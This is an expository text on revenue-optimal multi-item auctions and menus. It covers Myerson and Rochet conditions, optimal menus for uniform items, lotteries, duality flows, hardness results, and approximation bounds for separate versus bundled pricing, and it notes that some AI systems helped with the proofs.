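Both slopes must come from the same function, so the seller cannot choose them independently. Suppose she wants to sell the second item to everyone who values it at 1/2 or more, and the first item to everyone who values it at 1/2 or more, or at 1/4 or more if they also get the second. A higher value for an item never lowers the buyer's chance of getting it, so each item passes Myerson's test. But no prices produce this allocation. Each item alone has to cost 1/2. The pair has to cost 3/4 for buyers of the second item to add the first only if they value it at 1/4 or more, but it has to cost 1 for buyers of the first item to add the second only if they value it at 1/2 or more. If she charges 3/4 for the pair, a buyer with values 0.9 and 0.3 takes both items, although she meant to sell him only the first.

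An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, give Rochet's condition in another form, called cyclic monotonicity. If giving each type in a cycle the allocation meant for the next would raise their total value, no payments can make all of them report truthfully. With one item, comparing types two at a time is enough, but with several items a longer cycle can violate the condition even when every pair satisfies it.

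Another idea is to repeat Myerson's derivation along straight lines, adding up each buyer's gain along the line from (0, 0) to his values. With uniform values, each virtual value is the true value multiplied by (3 − 1/M²)/2, where M is the larger of the buyer's two values. The virtual values are positive when M exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.577, so maximizing for each type separately means giving both items to every buyer with M above this threshold. The average virtual value of this allocation is also about 0.577.

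No price achieves this. A buyer with values 0.6 and 0 should get the pair, so it can cost at most 0.6. A buyer with values 0.57 and 0.57 should get nothing, but he values the pair at 1.14 and would buy it at that price. The calculation still proves that no mechanism earns more than 0.577, because revenue equals the average virtual value in every truthful mechanism.

Adding up the gain along different paths gives different virtual values and different recommended allocations. With one item there is only one path, and the misreport that limits the seller is always a slight understatement of the buyer's value. With two items, a buyer who values both highly might be most tempted to understate her value for the first, the second or both. The most tempting misreport depends on the menu, so the seller cannot know which it is before she has found the best menu.

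### The best menu for two uniform items

Since the payment is the buyer's value minus his gain, the seller's revenue depends only on the function u. For two uniform items, integration by parts gives

revenue = ∫₀¹ u(1, x₂) dx₂ + ∫₀¹ u(x₁, 1) dx₁ − 3 ∫₀¹∫₀¹ u(x₁, x₂) dx₁ dx₂.

The first two terms are the gains of buyers who have the highest possible value for one of the items. The seller wants these gains to be large and all other gains to be small. But as a buyer's value for an item increases, the buyer's gain can rise at a rate of at most 1, because the probability of getting the item can't exceed 1. The seller therefore has to let the gain start rising before the value reaches its maximum.

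For one item, revenue is u(1) − 2∫u. Raising the slope of u at v raises u(1) by one unit and the integral by 1 − v units, so revenue changes by 1 − 2(1 − v) = 2v − 1, which is Myerson's virtual value.

To find the best menu for two items, Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias introduce two auxiliary functions on the square. The function z₁ starts at 0 where the first item is worthless and reaches 1 where its value is 1, and z₂ does the same for the second item. Both are never negative, and their slopes, each in the direction of its own item, may add up to at most 3 at any point. Integration by parts then shows that revenue is at most

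∫∫ (z₁ ∂u/∂x₁ + z₂ ∂u/∂x₂) dx₁ dx₂ ≤ ∫∫ (z₁ + z₂) dx₁ dx₂.

Any such pair therefore gives an upper limit on the revenue of any mechanism. A menu reaches this limit if the slopes add up to 3 wherever the buyer gains something, and each function is positive only where the buyer is certain to get the corresponding item.

These conditions determine the prices. Where the buyer buys only the first item, z₁ has to rise from 0 to 1 on its own. At a slope of 3, this takes a distance of 1/3, so the item must cost 2/3. Over the whole square, the two functions have to rise by a total of 2, again at a rate of 3, so the buyer must buy something with probability 2/3. With each item priced at 2/3, this happens when the pair costs (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862.

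| Buyer's values | Purchase | Price | Probability | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at least 0.667, the other below 0.195 | The item he values more | 0.667 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Both at least 0.195, total at least 0.862 | Both items | 0.862 | 0.536 | 0.462 |
| All others | Nothing | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

Total revenue is (12 + 2√2)/27, or about 0.549.

The menu combines separate sale with bundling. A buyer can still get one item alone, but for 0.667, a third more than the best separate price of 1/2. Adding the second item costs only 0.195 more, so four out of five customers take both. A buyer with values 0.75 and 0.05 would refuse the bundle at its best price, 0.816, but buys the first item alone from this menu.

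| | Separate prices | One bundle | Best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| Value lost because items stay unsold | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.196 |
| Gain the buyer keeps | 0.250 | 0.274 | 0.255 |

The best menu wastes slightly more value than the bundle, but the buyer keeps less of what remains. For this distribution, the bundle earns 99% of the optimal revenue and separate prices earn 91%, so a seller who bundles would gain less than 1% by switching to the best menu.

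### The Straight-Jacket Auction

Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias extend the same reasoning to m uniform items with the Straight-Jacket Auction. Despite its name, it offers a single buyer a fixed price for each number of items. Starting with one item and working up, the seller sets the price of r items so that a buyer who has no use for the other m − r would buy something with probability r/(m + 1). One item therefore costs m/(m + 1), and two cost (2m − √2)/(m + 1).

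| Items on sale | Any one | Any two | Any three | Any four | Any five | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.862 | | | | |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.146 | 1.226 | | | |
| 4 | 0.800 | 1.317 | 1.581 | 1.601 | | |
| 5 | 0.833 | 1.431 | 1.817 | – | 1.986 | |
| 6 | 0.857 | 1.512 | 1.986 | 2.286 | – | 2.377 |

With four items on sale, a buyer of three can add the fourth for 0.02. With five or six, the rule would price a set of all but one item above the full set, so nobody would buy it, and the table has a dash.

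The auction is optimal for up to six items, and Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias conjecture that it is optimal for any number. For more than two items, their proof shows that the auxiliary functions exist, without constructing them, provided that no part of the region where the auction sells is too large compared with its projections onto the sides of the cube. They could verify this condition only for up to six items.

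### Menus that need lotteries

The best menu can include a lottery, whereas every menu so far has contained only whole items. Daskalakis and colleagues solve such a case with two independent items. The buyer's value for the first item is uniform between 4 and 16, and their value for the second is uniform between 4 and 7. The best menu charges 12 for both items, or 8 for the second item and a 50% chance of getting the first.

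A buyer who values the first item at 8 or more always takes the pair. A buyer who values it less takes the lottery if half that value plus his value for the second item is at least 8. Two thirds of buyers take the pair, two ninths take the lottery and one ninth buy nothing, so revenue is 9.78. Without lotteries, the seller does best by charging about 11.94 for the pair and 5.50 for the second item alone, which earns 9.70.

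The half chance of getting the first item separates buyers better than any price for a whole item. People who value the first item modestly will pay something for the half chance, but it is unattractive to those who value the item highly, because they would give up half of a large value to save 4. With one item, the seller can get the same revenue from the better of two posted prices. Here the lottery is tied to the second item, and no single set of whole-item prices can replace it.

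The best menu may also need infinitely many entries. Daskalakis and colleagues found an example with two items whose values are independent, where the seller does best by offering a continuous range of lotteries that become more generous as the price rises. Chen and Gui show that, for a class of regular symmetric distributions, every entry a buyer pays for in the best menu gives one of the items for certain.

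A best mechanism may not exist. Suppose one item is worth at least t with probability (t − 1)/t² for every t of 2 or more, and nothing otherwise. A price of t earns 1 − 1/t, so a higher price always earns more and no price earns 1. Hart and Nisan (2026), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, prove that a best mechanism does exist if the buyer's average value is finite, whatever the number of items and however their values are correlated.

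### Higher values, lower revenue

When a seller has one item, her maximum revenue never falls if buyers value it more, because at least as many of them will buy at any fixed price. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny showed in 2015 that with two items, her maximum revenue can fall when buyers value the items more.

For example, suppose a seller faces one of thirteen equally likely buyers and cannot tell which one. A buyer who is indifferent between options takes the more expensive one.

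| Number of buyers | Value of first item | Value of second item | Purchase | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | First item | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | Second item | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Both | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Second item | 2 |

The best menu charges 1 for the first item, 2 for the second and 4 for both, and the thirteen buyers together pay 30. If the last buyer's value for the first item rises from 1 to 2, he gains 1 from buying that item alone and nothing from the other options. He therefore switches to it and pays 1 instead of 2, so revenue falls to 29.

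The seller cannot prevent this by changing the menu. If she stops selling the first item alone, the last buyer pays 4 for the pair, but she loses four sales at 1 and earns 28. If she lowers the price of the pair to 3, the four best customers also pay less, and she earns 27. Lotteries do not help either.

In this example, the pair costs more than the two items bought separately, so the seller must be able to stop a buyer from coming back for the second item. Ben Moshe and colleagues discuss a similar menu from Hart and Reny's paper and study mechanisms in which a buyer with higher values never pays less. The anomaly also makes proofs harder. With one item, a researcher can replace an awkward distribution with a simpler one that has higher values and be sure that revenue has not fallen. Hart and Nisan point out that this shortcut fails with several items.

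### Correlated values and very long menus

If the buyer's values for two items are correlated, the simple methods can earn only a tiny fraction of the best mechanism's revenue. To see why, suppose the buyer's total value varies enormously, with values of (5,000, 5,000) with probability 0.0001, (0, 100) with probability 0.01, and (1, 0) otherwise.

The best bundle price earns 1.01, and separate prices earn 2.00. A menu that charges 1 for the first item, 100 for the second and 5,001 for the pair earns 2.49. The rare buyer who values both items gains 4,999 whether he takes the first item alone or the pair. Each kind of buyer wants a different mix of items, so the seller can charge the rarer and richer buyers much more without making them switch to a cheaper option.

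However, each menu entry earns at most BRev. Everyone who buys an entry at price s values the bundle at s or more, so selling only the bundle at price s would earn at least as much as that entry does. A menu with k entries therefore earns at most k times BRev, and a seller who wants to earn far more than BRev needs a long menu.

Lotteries let the seller offer many more mixes of two items than the three possible with whole items. In *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, Hart and Nisan (2013) construct distributions in which the revenue contributions of more and more menu entries add up without limit, while BRev, the best revenue from selling the bundle, stays the same. For such distributions, separate prices, the bundle and every menu without lotteries earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue. The same is true of any menu with a fixed maximum number of entries, even if it includes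 lotteries. Patrick Briest and colleagues had already proved the result for menus without lotteries when the buyer wants only one of three or more items, but they left the two-item case open.

A seller can make these large gains only with a menu on which buyers with higher values sometimes pay less. Ben Moshe and colleagues prove that, for two items, a seller who rules out such menus earns at most twice BRev. The menu in the example earns more, and on it a buyer with values (0, 100) pays 100, while one with values (102, 100) would take the first item and pay 1.

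The theorem's practical importance depends on how widely values vary. If the buyer's total value always lies between 1 and h, the chance that it exceeds t is at most BRev/t. The average total value is then at most (1 + ln h) times BRev, and no mechanism can earn more than that average. With h = 100, selling the bundle therefore earns at least about 18% of the optimum. Its share could fall to 1% only if the highest total value were about 10⁴³ times the lowest. So the theorem rules out a universal guarantee for simple menus, but it does not imply that a seller of ordinary goods would lose nearly all the possible revenue by using one.

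### Upper bounds from weighted misreports

A researcher who has found a good menu still needs to know whether a better one exists. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) gives a general method for finding upper bounds on revenue. The method replaces Myerson's single chain of misreports with a network.

Suppose that a buyer's values have finitely many possible combinations, and that type t occurs with probability f(t). For every pair of types, the researcher picks a weight λ(t′, t) ≥ 0 for the misreport in which type t′ claims to be t. One can picture the weights as water flowing from t′ to t. Each type adds an amount equal to its own probability and passes on everything it receives, until all the water drains away at types that might prefer to stay out of the sale. Each choice of weights defines a virtual value for every item j and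 type t:

Φⱼ(t) = tⱼ − (1/f(t)) Σ λ(t′, t)(t′ⱼ − tⱼ),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The correction is large if much water arrives from types with higher values for the item, because selling it to t then gives those types a more tempting misreport.

For each misreport, the truthfulness condition requires that a buyer of type t′ gains at least as much from honesty as from claiming to be type t. Multiplying these conditions by their weights and adding them up gives a lower bound on the buyer's average gain, and so an upper bound on the seller's revenue. This upper bound is the average sum of the positive virtual values.

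Suppose two items are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Let the type (2, 2) send 1/8 to each of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let each of those send 3/8 to (1, 1), which is the 1/8 it received plus its own probability of 1/4.

| Type | Probability | Inflow | Virtual value, first item | Virtual value, second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 | 0.5 |
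| (1, 2) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The positive virtual values average (4 + 2.5 + 2.5)/4 = 2.25. A bundle price of 3 sells to everyone except (1, 1) and earns 2.25, so no mechanism can earn more, even one that uses lotteries.

With one item, sending all the flow from each value to the next lower one gives Myerson's virtual values. If a value has a lower virtual value than the next lower value does, ironing adds a loop of flow between the two. This raises the virtual value of the higher one and lowers that of the other until they are equal.

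With several items, any flow gives a correct upper bound on revenue, but most of these bounds are too high. Adding up gains along straight lines from (0, 0) amounts to sending all the flow towards that corner, which gave a bound of 0.577 for two uniform items, while the best possible revenue is 0.549. The hard part is finding the right flow and the best menu together, since each identifies the other. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that an exact bound exists for one buyer and most smooth distributions. They find it by solving a transport problem, in which the cost of moving a unit of probability from one type to another is the distance between their values. Computers can also search for good bounds, which are useful for judging learned auctions.

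### Items that each have only two possible values

*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, October 2026) uses flows to find the optimal auction for any number of additive bidders and any number of items when all values are independent and each is either a or b with the same probabilities. This auction uses no lotteries, but it earns at least as much as any DSIC and individually rational mechanism that uses them.

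If at least one bidder reports the high value b for an item, the item goes to one of those bidders. For each bidder, the auction also counts the items for which he alone reports the high value. The bidder with the largest count gets all the items for which everyone reports the low value, provided that his count reaches a reserve. Otherwise those items stay unsold.

Given the other bids, a bidder can buy single items at b each from the set that none of his rivals values highly, or buy the whole set at a discount. The value of the whole set to him depends only on how many of its items he values at b. This count reduces the problem to one dimension, so Liu and colleagues can calculate virtual values for it as Myerson did for a single value. They then construct a flow whose bound equals the auction's revenue.

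With two bidders and two items worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, a separate Myerson auction for each item earns 3. The new auction earns 3.125, as Yao had found for this case. The extra revenue arises when both bidders value one item at 1 and exactly one of them values the other at 2. That bidder then gets both items for 3, whereas separate auctions would gain nothing on average from selling the low-value item.

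### Why a general formula is unlikely

The same paper proves that finding the exact optimum is #P-hard in general when an item can have more than two values. This makes it at least as hard as, for example, counting how many subsets of a long list of numbers add up to a given total. Computer scientists do not expect a fast method for such problems. Earlier hardness proofs for a single additive buyer needed items with different distributions, but Liu and colleagues show that the problem is still hard when all the items have the same distribution.

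| Bidders | Items | Possible values per item | Exact DSIC optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any number | Two | Explicit auction |
| Fixed number | Fixed number | Any number | Fast |
| Fixed number | Any number | Fixed number | Fast |
| Any number | Fixed number | Fixed number | Fast |
| One | Any number | Any number | #P-hard |
| Any number | Two | Any number | #P-hard |

For one buyer, the proof starts with m items that are each worth a or a + 1, with probabilities chosen so that bundle prices of ma and ma + 1 earn exactly the same revenue. It then adds a few rare values in between, close to a + 1/m. If all of a buyer's values are among these, his total is very close to ma + 1, and whether it reaches that price depends on whether certain whole numbers add up to a target. The number of combinations that reach the target determines which of the two prices earns more. One of them is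 always optimal among all mechanisms, and a seller could easily charge it, but it is hard to find out which one it is.

A seller who picks the wrong price loses almost nothing, because the choice between the two prices matters only for extremely rare buyers. The theorem is therefore evidence against a neat formula for the exact optimum, but not against good approximations. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias cite two earlier methods that get arbitrarily close to the optimum when the items' values are independent and identically distributed. The methods take longer to run as the permitted error shrinks.

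With two items, the problem becomes difficult as the number of bidders grows. A DSIC mechanism has to satisfy separate conditions for every combination of the other bids, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. BIC conditions have to hold only on average over the other bids, and for two items a computer can find the best BIC auction quickly. The best DSIC mechanism is therefore harder to find, and in some cases it is also less profitable. Liu and colleagues developed this proof with OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro, which did much of the technical work.

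In *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) name falling revenue, infinitely long menus and computational hardness among the clearest obstacles to extending Myerson's solution.

*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, November 2026) contains the first explicit optimum for several additive bidders and several items whose values are independent and follow the same continuous distribution. Okada and Mikami prove that an affine maximizer is the best DSIC auction for two bidders and two items if all values are uniform between c and c + 1 and c is at least 91/15, or about 6.07. They checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean. For values between 0 and 1, they solve the problem only for a seller who must always sell both items.

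## How much revenue the two simple methods can lose

Since the optimum is hard to find, a seller needs to know how much revenue she can lose by using a simple method instead. For one additive buyer with independent values, theorists study how large the ratio of Rev to SRev, to BRev, or to the higher of the two can be. If the ratio is never more than 2, for example, the simple method earns at least half of the optimal revenue for any distributions of the values.

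Hartline explains that computer scientists took this measure from the study of approximation algorithms, which they judge by the fraction of the optimum they achieve in the worst case. A ratio does not depend on the size of the sale, so the same guarantee applies to a shop selling pencils and a government selling spectrum licences.

Hart and Nisan give a short proof that when the values of two items are independent and have the same distribution (i.i.d.), the bundle earns at least two thirds of SRev, whatever that distribution is. Suppose the best price for either item alone is p, which the buyer accepts with probability a, so SRev is 2ap. If the seller offers the bundle for p, the buyer accepts whenever he values at least one item at p or more, which has probability a(2 − a). If she charges 2p, he accepts whenever he values both at p or more, which has probability a². The price p earns at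 least (4/3)ap, two thirds of SRev, if a is at most 2/3, and the price 2p does otherwise. The bundle earns exactly two thirds of SRev when each item is worth 1 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise.

### Ordinary values and rare high values

Comparing a simple method with Rev is harder, because nobody has a formula for the best mechanism. Hart and Nisan proved in 2012 that separate prices earn at least half of Rev for any two independent items, and at least 73% if the items are i.i.d. For m independent items, they guaranteed a share of Rev proportional to 1/(ln m)², which Xinye Li and Andrew Yao improved to 1/ln m in 2013. That guarantee can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because in the earlier example with extremely high values the bundle earns about ln m times as much as separate prices. Selling only the bundle can do even worse, as it may earn only about 1/m of SRev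 when the items sell best at very different prices.

However, the two methods fail under different conditions. Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014) that the better of the two always earns at least a sixth of Rev, no matter how many items there are. Their proof splits each item's possible values into ordinary and high ones, an idea they took from Li and Yao.

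Let r be SRev, and call a value high if it exceeds r. If the best price for item j alone earns rⱼ, the buyer's value for it is high with probability at most rⱼ/r, since otherwise a price of r would earn more than rⱼ. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the buyer has at most one high value on average. Babaioff and colleagues show that Rev is at most the revenue a seller could earn from the high values plus the average total of the other values, and then bound each part.

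The high values contribute at most 2r. If only one item has a high value, the seller's best option is to set a price for that item. If several do, the best mechanism earns at most the separate revenue from those items multiplied by how many there are. Given that a particular item has a high value, the average number of items with high values, including that one, is at most 2, which gives the bound of 2r.

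The ordinary values add up, on average, to at most four times what the better method earns. No ordinary value exceeds r, which keeps the variance of their total below 2r². If the total averages less than 4r, separate prices earn at least a quarter of that average. If it averages 4r or more, its standard deviation is at most about 35% of the average, so the total is fairly predictable. At least 65% of buyers then accept a bundle price equal to 40% of the average, so the bundle earns more than a quarter of the average. Adding 2 and 4 gives the factor of 6.

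The main advance by Babaioff and colleagues was their choice of boundary. Li and Yao's boundary rose with the number of items, so a seller could weaken the guarantee by adding a hundred nearly worthless items. Babaioff and colleagues used SRev as the boundary for every item, and adding nearly worthless items hardly changes SRev.

Will Ma and David Simchi-Levi lowered the factor to 5.2 in *Reaping the Benefits of Bundling under High Production Costs* (2015). It stayed there for eleven years, until several improvements appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. Cai, Gupta and colleagues at Google reached 3.52 in *Improved Revenue Guarantees for Selling Separately and Bundling*, with a proof that Cogentic, a system of AI agents, found autonomously. Giannakopoulos and Hahn reached 3, and Yichen Huang reached 2.645 in *A Bulow-Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation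 Bounds for Simple Auctions*. In a revised version of their paper dated November 3, Giannakopoulos and Hahn lowered the factor to 2.5, so the better method always earns at least 40% of Rev.

### Why the factor is more than two

If the seller has different kinds of items, both methods can earn much less than the seller could. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that the seller may earn almost twice as much as with either method by dividing the items into groups and selling each group as a bundle.

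Suppose a seller has a great many small items whose total value is almost certainly close to 2, but whose individual values vary so widely that she would earn almost nothing by selling them separately. She also has one item that is worth 2 million with a probability of one in a million, and nothing otherwise. If she prices every item separately, she earns about 2 on average, nearly all of it from the rare item. If she sells everything as one bundle, she also earns about 2, because a low price brings in almost nothing for the rare item and hardly anyone accepts a high one. But if she bundles only the small items for slightly less than 2 and sells the rare item separately for 2 million, she earns about 4.

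Huang gets past a factor of 2 by adding a pair of items that the seller should bundle with each other but not with anything else. Each item in the pair is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 3/5, 1/5, 1/15 and 2/15. Huang lowers the rare item's contribution to 1.20 to keep SRev at 2.

| Group | Separate prices | A price for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Many small items | about 0 | 2.00 |
| Pair | 0.80 | 0.84 |
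| Rare item | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Total | 2.00 | 4.04 |

A single bundle of everything still earns only about 2, because the pair is worth nothing to 36% of buyers, who refuse to pay much more than 2. At a price of 3, for example, the seller earns about 1.92. Setting a price for each group therefore earns 2.02 times as much as either simple method. Huang raises the factor to 2.11 by replacing the pair with a more elaborate group. Giannakopoulos and Hahn reach 2.19 with an example in which the better menu does not simply divide the items into groups. The exact worst-case factor therefore lies between 2.19 and 2.5.

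### Upper bounds from capped values

Giannakopoulos and Hahn derive most of their results from one inequality. Choose any cap cⱼ for the value Xⱼ of each item, and let Yⱼ be the amount by which the value exceeds its cap, or zero if it does not. Then

Rev ≤ Σⱼ max{rⱼ, E[min(Xⱼ, cⱼ)]} + E[Σⱼ Yⱼ − maxⱼ Yⱼ].

The last term leaves out the largest excess, so it counts only cases where at least two items exceed their caps. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove the inequality with weighted misreports, as in the flow method described earlier. They send each buyer's weight towards lower values of the item with the largest excess.

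For two items with uniformly distributed values, the inequality with caps of zero gives an upper bound of 0.833 on revenue. Raising the caps to about 0.293 lowers the bound to 0.618, much closer to the optimal revenue of 0.549.

Suppose two items each earn r alone, and set both caps to r. Each value exceeds r + t with probability at most r/(r + t), because otherwise a price of r + t would earn more than r. Both values exceed r + t with at most the square of this probability. Adding up over all t shows that the smaller excess averages at most r. Rev is therefore at most 2r + r, or 1.5 times SRev. Giannakopoulos and Hahn generalize this to m items, with any distributions, and find that Rev is at most Hₘ times SRev, where

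Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For two items, separate prices thus earn at least two thirds of Rev. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny had earlier proved that they earn at least 62%. Hₘ is about 2.9 for ten items and 7.5 for a thousand. For up to six items, Hₘ is below 2.5, so the guarantee for separate prices alone is better than the general guarantee for the better of the two methods.

To get the factor of 2.5, Giannakopoulos and Hahn choose each cap so that the capped value averages exactly rⱼ. The first sum then equals SRev. If several items often had values far above their caps, the bundle would sell well at a high price, so BRev limits how large the remaining term can be. The result is

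Rev ≤ (7/6) SRev + (4/3) BRev.

GPT models helped Giannakopoulos and Hahn find the estimates for the last steps. The models also suggested slightly better bounds, so 2.5 is unlikely to be the final figure. Giannakopoulos and Hahn left those bounds out because the proofs were obscure and added no insight.

The table shows how large Rev can be relative to each method.

| Values | Method | Proven limit | Worst known examples |
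|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Better of the two | 2.5 | 2.19 |
| Independent | Separate prices | Hₘ | of the order of ln m |
| Independent | Bundle | just under m + 1 | m |
| I.i.d. | Better of the two | 2.15 | 1.19 |
| I.i.d. | Bundle | 2.5 | 1.79 |
| Two i.i.d. items | Separate prices | 1.2785 | 1.2785 |

The 1.79 comes from Kupfer, whose example has many items and a bundle that earns 55.9% of SRev. In the examples for the better of the two methods, much less revenue is lost when the items are i.i.d., because the seller then cannot combine small items with a rare expensive one. Ma and Simchi-Levi found the example that reaches 1.19, using only two items.

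They also give a simpler example. Suppose a buyer values each of two items independently at 0 with probability 1/9, and at 1 or 2 with probability 4/9 each. The best separate prices and the best bundle price both earn 16/9, or about 1.78. If the seller charges 3 for the pair and 2 for either item alone, she still earns 16/9 from selling the pair. She also sells one item to the about 10% of buyers who value one at 2 and the other at 0, which raises revenue to 160/81, or about 1.98.

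The table has an exact answer only for two i.i.d. items sold separately. The optimal revenue is at most 1 + w times the revenue from separate prices, where w ≈ 0.2785 solves w·eʷ = 1/e. The earlier example with extremely high values, in which the bundle earns 28% more than separate prices, reaches this limit. Hart and Nisan had this example in 2012 but could only prove an upper bound of 1.368.

Giannakopoulos and Hahn close the gap by treating the choice of the worst distribution and the best mechanism as a single optimization problem. They allow only values that are multiples of 1/K, and for every K they find a flow that gives an upper bound equal to the revenue in an actual example. With K = 2, an item can be worth 0, 1/2 or 1, and the limit is 1.125. Two items that are each worth 1/2 or 1 with equal probability reach this limit. As K grows, the limit rises towards 1.2785.

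### A second bidder for the bundle

For one regular item, Bulow and Klemperer's theorem implies that a second-price auction between two bidders earns at least as much as offering the best price to one. Huang proves a similar theorem for bundles of any number of items whose values are independent and have regular distributions. If a second bidder with the same distributions joins the first, a second-price auction of the bundle, with no reserve, earns at least Rev for the original bidder alone. The single-item theorem does not imply this result, because a sum of regular values need not be regular. Even when the sum is regular, that theorem only compares the auction with BRev.

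Let S be one bidder's total value for the items, and S′ the other's. The auction earns the lower of the two, which averages

E[min(S, S′)] = E[S] − G(S), where G(S) = ½ E|S − S′|.

G measures how much the total value varies from one bidder to another. Huang therefore has to show that when the seller offers a menu to a single buyer, the part of his total value that she doesn't collect averages at least G(S).

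She fails to collect value when the buyer keeps a gain u, or when she does not allocate some of the items. Let ℓ be the value of what she does not allocate. This alone need not be as large as G(S). If every buyer pays the same price for the bundle, for instance, ℓ is always zero although the totals vary. Huang therefore subtracts the buyer's gain first and studies

w = S − u = payment + ℓ.

In the example, w is the same for every buyer. The main step is to prove that G(w) ≤ E[ℓ] for every truthful menu. The theorem then follows, because

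revenue = E[w] − E[ℓ] ≤ E[w] − G(w) = E[min(w, w′)] ≤ E[min(S, S′)],

where w′ is the same quantity for an independent second buyer. The last inequality holds because a truthful buyer's gain is never negative, so w cannot exceed S.

To prove the main step, suppose the buyer gets item j with probability xⱼ, and raise his value for it by a small amount δ. He could keep the same menu entry and gain δxⱼ more, so in a truthful mechanism his gain must rise by at least that much. His total value rises by δ, so w rises by at most δ(1 − xⱼ), and not at all if he is certain to get the item.

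Next, fix the values of all the other items. Let F and f be the distribution and density of item j's value, and write g(s) for w when that value is s. The variation in w due to this item is

G(g) = ∫ F(s)(1 − F(s)) g′(s) ds.

Regularity implies that F(s)(1 − F(s)) ≤ s f(s). To see why, recall that a regular item's revenue curve is concave and that its slope is the virtual value, s − (1 − F(s))/f(s). A tangent to a concave curve never falls below it. If we extend the tangent from the point for price s to the point where every buyer accepts, it must therefore end at zero or above:

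s(1 − F(s)) + F(s)[s − (1 − F(s))/f(s)] ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives the inequality. The variation due to item j is therefore at most the average of s g′(s), which is at most the average of s(1 − xⱼ), the average value of item j that the seller leaves unallocated.

Finally, Huang turns one buyer's values into another's by changing one item at a time. The difference in w between the two buyers is at most the sum of the changes in w at each step. Since the values are independent, each step changes one item between two random values while the others stay fixed, so the single-item bound applies. Adding up these bounds gives G(w) ≤ E[ℓ].

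The table follows the proof for two uniform items when the menu contains only the bundle, at its best price of 0.816.

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.544 |
| Unallocated value, E[ℓ] | 0.181 |
| Variation, G(w) | 0.073 |
| Lower of w and w′ | 0.653 |
| Lower of S and S′, the auction's revenue | 0.767 |

The auction's revenue of 0.767 is well above the optimal 0.549 from one buyer.

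The theorem also gives a guarantee for a seller with only one bidder. In the two-bidder auction, each bidder faces the other's total value as a price. A random price cannot earn more on average than the best fixed price, so each bidder pays at most BRev on average, and Rev is at most 2 BRev for regular items. Hedyeh Beyhaghi and colleagues proved the best earlier factor, 18, in 2025.

No factor smaller than 2 is possible. Suppose one item's value is uniform between 0.99 and 1, and the other is worth at least y with probability 1/(1 + y). Both distributions are regular. Selling the items separately at prices of 0.99 and 99 earns an expected 0.99 from each, or 1.98 in total. Selling them as a bundle earns at most 1 in expectation, because a buyer will pay a price p above 1 only if the second item is worth at least p − 1 to them, which has probability 1/p.

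Separate auctions have a weaker guarantee. Even if all items are regular, the number of bidders that separate auctions need to match Rev from one bidder can grow with ln m. The theorem also depends on starting with only one bidder. With two, a seller who uses only the bundle may need a number of extra bidders that grows exponentially with the number of items.

### Items that are not regular

If an item is not regular, its variation can exceed its unallocated value. Huang shows that the difference is at most twice the area between the item's revenue curve and the ironed version of that curve, and that this is never more than rⱼ. Summing over the items gives Rev ≤ SRev + 2 BRev, so the better of the two methods earns at least a third of the optimal revenue.

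To lower the factor, Huang measures variation differently. The quantity G(w) is the integral of F(1 − F), where F is now the distribution of w. Replacing F(1 − F) with −F ln F gives a larger number, called the cumulative entropy, and the average unallocated value plus SRev is still enough to cover it. Because the proof now subtracts more from the average of w, less is left for the bundle to account for. If the best bundle price earns BRev, the total value exceeds t with probability at most BRev/t. Under the old measure, what remains can be as large as 2 BRev, but under the new one it is at most π²/6, or about 1.645, times BRev. So

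Rev ≤ SRev + (π²/6) BRev.

Huang had the idea of using variation to prove the theorem for regular items. ChatGPT-6 Astra then extended the argument to irregular items and developed the entropy version.

Giannakopoulos and Hahn have the better overall factor, but Huang's inequality gives a tighter upper bound on Rev when SRev is more than about 1.87 times BRev. For the three items worth 100, 10,000 and a million, SRev is 3 and BRev is about 1.01, so Huang's bound is 4.66 and theirs is 4.85. Separate prices are optimal in this example, so Rev is only 3.

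The result about a second bidder does not extend to irregular items. Huang constructs distributions for which even the better of separate auctions and a bundle auction needs on the order of ln m bidders to match Rev from one bidder. However, to get 99% of Rev, the seller needs only a fixed number of bidders, regardless of the number of items.

### Worst cases and ordinary sales

A factor of 2.5 corresponds to losing 60% of the possible revenue, but a seller who uses simple prices can lose much less. With two uniform items, for example, she loses about 1% by selling only the bundle. The worst known examples combine huge numbers of small items with an expensive item that almost nobody wants. A seller with these items would probably think of pricing the expensive one separately.

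For some large families of distributions, one of the two methods loses nothing. In *On Deterministic Optimal Mechanisms in a Two-Item Setting*, Thirumulanathan (2026) considers two independent items whose densities never fall as the value rises. The bundle is optimal if the lowest possible values of both items are high enough. If only one item's lowest value is high, separate prices are optimal, and the seller charges that lowest value for that item. The earlier argument for discounting the pair does not apply here, because every buyer already takes that item.

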